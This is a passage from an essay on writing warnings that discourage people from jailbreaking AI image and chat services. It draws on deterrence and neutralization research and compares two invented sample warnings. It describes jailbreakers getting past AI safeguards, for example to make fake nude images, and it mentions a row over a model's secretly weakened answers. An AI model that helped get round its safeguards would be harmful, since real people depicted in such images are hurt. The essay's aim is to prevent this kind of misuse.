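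Answering an excuse might also teach it to people who had never thought of it. Barlow's results are some evidence against this, since answering excuses reduced the intention to break rules overall. But participants responded right after reading the message, and a month later they might remember the excuse and forget the reply. A company can reduce this risk by stating the fact that defeats an excuse without repeating the excuse.

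Such a fact has to be specific. *Do moral reminders really reduce cheating?* (2018), from the University of Amsterdam, reports that recalling the Ten Commandments did not reduce cheating in a replication with 4,647 participants, even in laboratories with more religious participants. A request to "use AI responsibly" is vaguer than the Ten Commandments and is unlikely to work better.

### Four choices

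A warning about jailbreaking can threaten people or give them a reason not to do it. According to deterrence theory, threats reduce violations, but according to reactance theory and Sherman's account of defiance, they provoke people who think the rule is unfair. There is evidence for both views, and which one holds depends on the audience and on whether anyone carries out the threat. Trinkle and colleagues think messages that stress certain and severe punishment are likely to reduce violations, but they studied employees' intentions to break an organization's policy. Employees can lose their jobs, while a hobbyist who can open another account with a spare email address has much less to fear.

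Giving most hobbyists a reason seems better than threatening them. Threats make more sense for people who sell jailbroken access or make sexual images of classmates, provided the threats are true. The Dutch police could truthfully tell gamers that DDoS attacks are illegal, which many did not know. In most countries, a government that called all jailbreaking illegal would be misleading people, and forum users would quickly notice.

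A message can justify a rule by citing "safety" in general or by describing someone who gets hurt. "Safety" covers everything from rude limericks to biological weapons, so a jailbreaker can think of the limericks and conclude that the company is overcautious. Neutralization theory suggests describing a victim, because people find it easier to break a rule when no victim comes to mind. The Dutch advertisement about friends who can't play is weak evidence for this. *Dishonesty neutralisation and nudging* (Mutyavaviri et al., 2024) also reports that prompts emphasizing empathy were remarkably effective in dissuading bank fraud. However, this finding comes from interviews with bank customers, who may never have been tempted to commit fraud.

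The victim must be someone the audience can sympathize with, which rules out the company and probably its shareholders. Naming a real woman shown in faked pictures could hurt her again, so a campaign should do so only if she has chosen to speak publicly. An unnamed but familiar figure, such as a girl in the reader's class, may be almost as effective.

Companies also have to decide how much to boast about their safeguards. No experiment seems to have compared calling a product unbreakable with admitting its limits, so the case for modesty is an inference from Pliny's love of a challenge, which the software crackers studied by Goode and Cruise shared. Such people hear "unbreakable" as an invitation, and a single screenshot can disprove the claim. Admitting limits could encourage some attackers, but most people who read jailbreak forums already know that safeguards fail, and a company can acknowledge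 gaps in its filters without specifying them.

Finally, a warning can name the person ("jailbreaker") or the act ("jailbreaking"). According to Piracy Monitor's *Behavioral research*, Grolleau and Meunier prefer nouns in anti-piracy messages, such as "pirates" instead of "people who pirate". The idea comes from experiments in which people cheated less after reading "Don't be a cheater" than after reading "Don't cheat", presumably because they didn't want to think of themselves as cheaters. FORRT's *When cheating would make you a cheater*, which records attempts to repeat the original study, lists successful replications, including one that found a small effect when its results were pooled.

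A message like "Don't be a cheater" can work only if people are ashamed of the label. Hardly anyone wants to be called a cheater, but the members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak chose to join a forum with "jailbreak" in its name. Many of them would probably see "Don't be a jailbreaker" as publicity for jailbreaking. The message would also group people who want a gory story with people who make fake nudes.

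In *The rising tide of piracy*, Whitman and Cox study a related approach, presenting piracy as damaging to a person's reputation. With jailbreaking, the effect on reputation depends on the act. Beating a new model's safeguards improves a hobbyist's reputation on a forum, but making a fake nude of a classmate would disgrace him almost anywhere else. A message about reputation should therefore mention the fake nude and leave out the jailbreak.

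### One warning, written twice

Suppose an image service tells its users, "Do not attempt to bypass our safeguards." Here are two ways to rewrite that warning, both invented for comparison and untested.

> Illustration A: This is a warning to jailbreakers. Our safety systems cannot be beaten. Thousands of people try every week, and they all fail. Anyone who endangers AI safety will lose their account and may face legal action.

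> Illustration B: Don't use this service to undress someone in a photo. The fake picture would show a real person, and people who know her will recognize her. We close the accounts of people who do this. Our filters don't catch everything, so if you find a way past them, please tell us here.

Illustration A gives hobbyists a challenge, tells them thousands of others have taken it up, and never mentions anyone who could be hurt. It is also odd to threaten people for breaking something that supposedly can't be broken.

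Illustration B still contains a threat, but ties it to an act that most hobbyists would condemn. It answers the excuse that the picture is only a fake by pointing out who will recognize the woman in it. That won't sway someone who doesn't care about her, and only the threat might stop him. Its last sentence gives hobbyists who say they serve the public something useful to do, as long as the company reads their reports and doesn't punish them for reporting.

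Illustration B covers only one act, so the company would need different wording for malware or weapons. It may not be able to write an honest warning about a novelist's gory scene, because there is no real victim to describe. The company could instead say that it has chosen not to offer such scenes, which is true and gives the novelist less to dispute than a claim about danger would.

Platforms can use the same approach when they remove a post. Most members of a jailbreak forum read without posting, so a moderator who corrects one person in public also addresses a large audience. In an experiment on objections to offensive posts, Zhao, Bazarova and colleagues found that onlookers supported objections that appealed to the offender. A moderator who explains what a fake picture does to the woman in it may therefore persuade readers even if the poster ignores the explanation.

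### When the company is the wrong messenger

A well-written message can fail if the company's conduct contradicts it. In 2023, OpenAI threatened to ban people who kept asking for prohibited content while its president publicly praised jailbreakers, so a hobbyist could reasonably believe whichever statement suited him. Jailbreakers would react badly if Anthropic asked them to respect other people's work after its settlement over pirated books, and they would have reacted badly to an appeal to honesty during the row over Claude Fable 5's secretly weakened answers.

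A hypocritical company can still be right that a fake picture hurts the woman in it, but listeners who want a reason to ignore her can talk about how the company trained its model instead. So it may be better for someone else to speak, such as a victim who wants to or a jailbreaker whom other jailbreakers respect. There is little evidence on how much the speaker matters. The Dutch police tried two versions of their information page, one presented by a uniformed officer and the other by the head of an e-sports company, and visitors behaved almost identically on both. But about 85% of visitors to each page left at once, so few can have noticed who was speaking.

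Having someone else deliver a threat can't make up for the company never carrying it out. If users can still find illegal pictures on X weeks after its warning about Grok, and the accounts that posted them are still open, users will reasonably conclude that the warning was for show.
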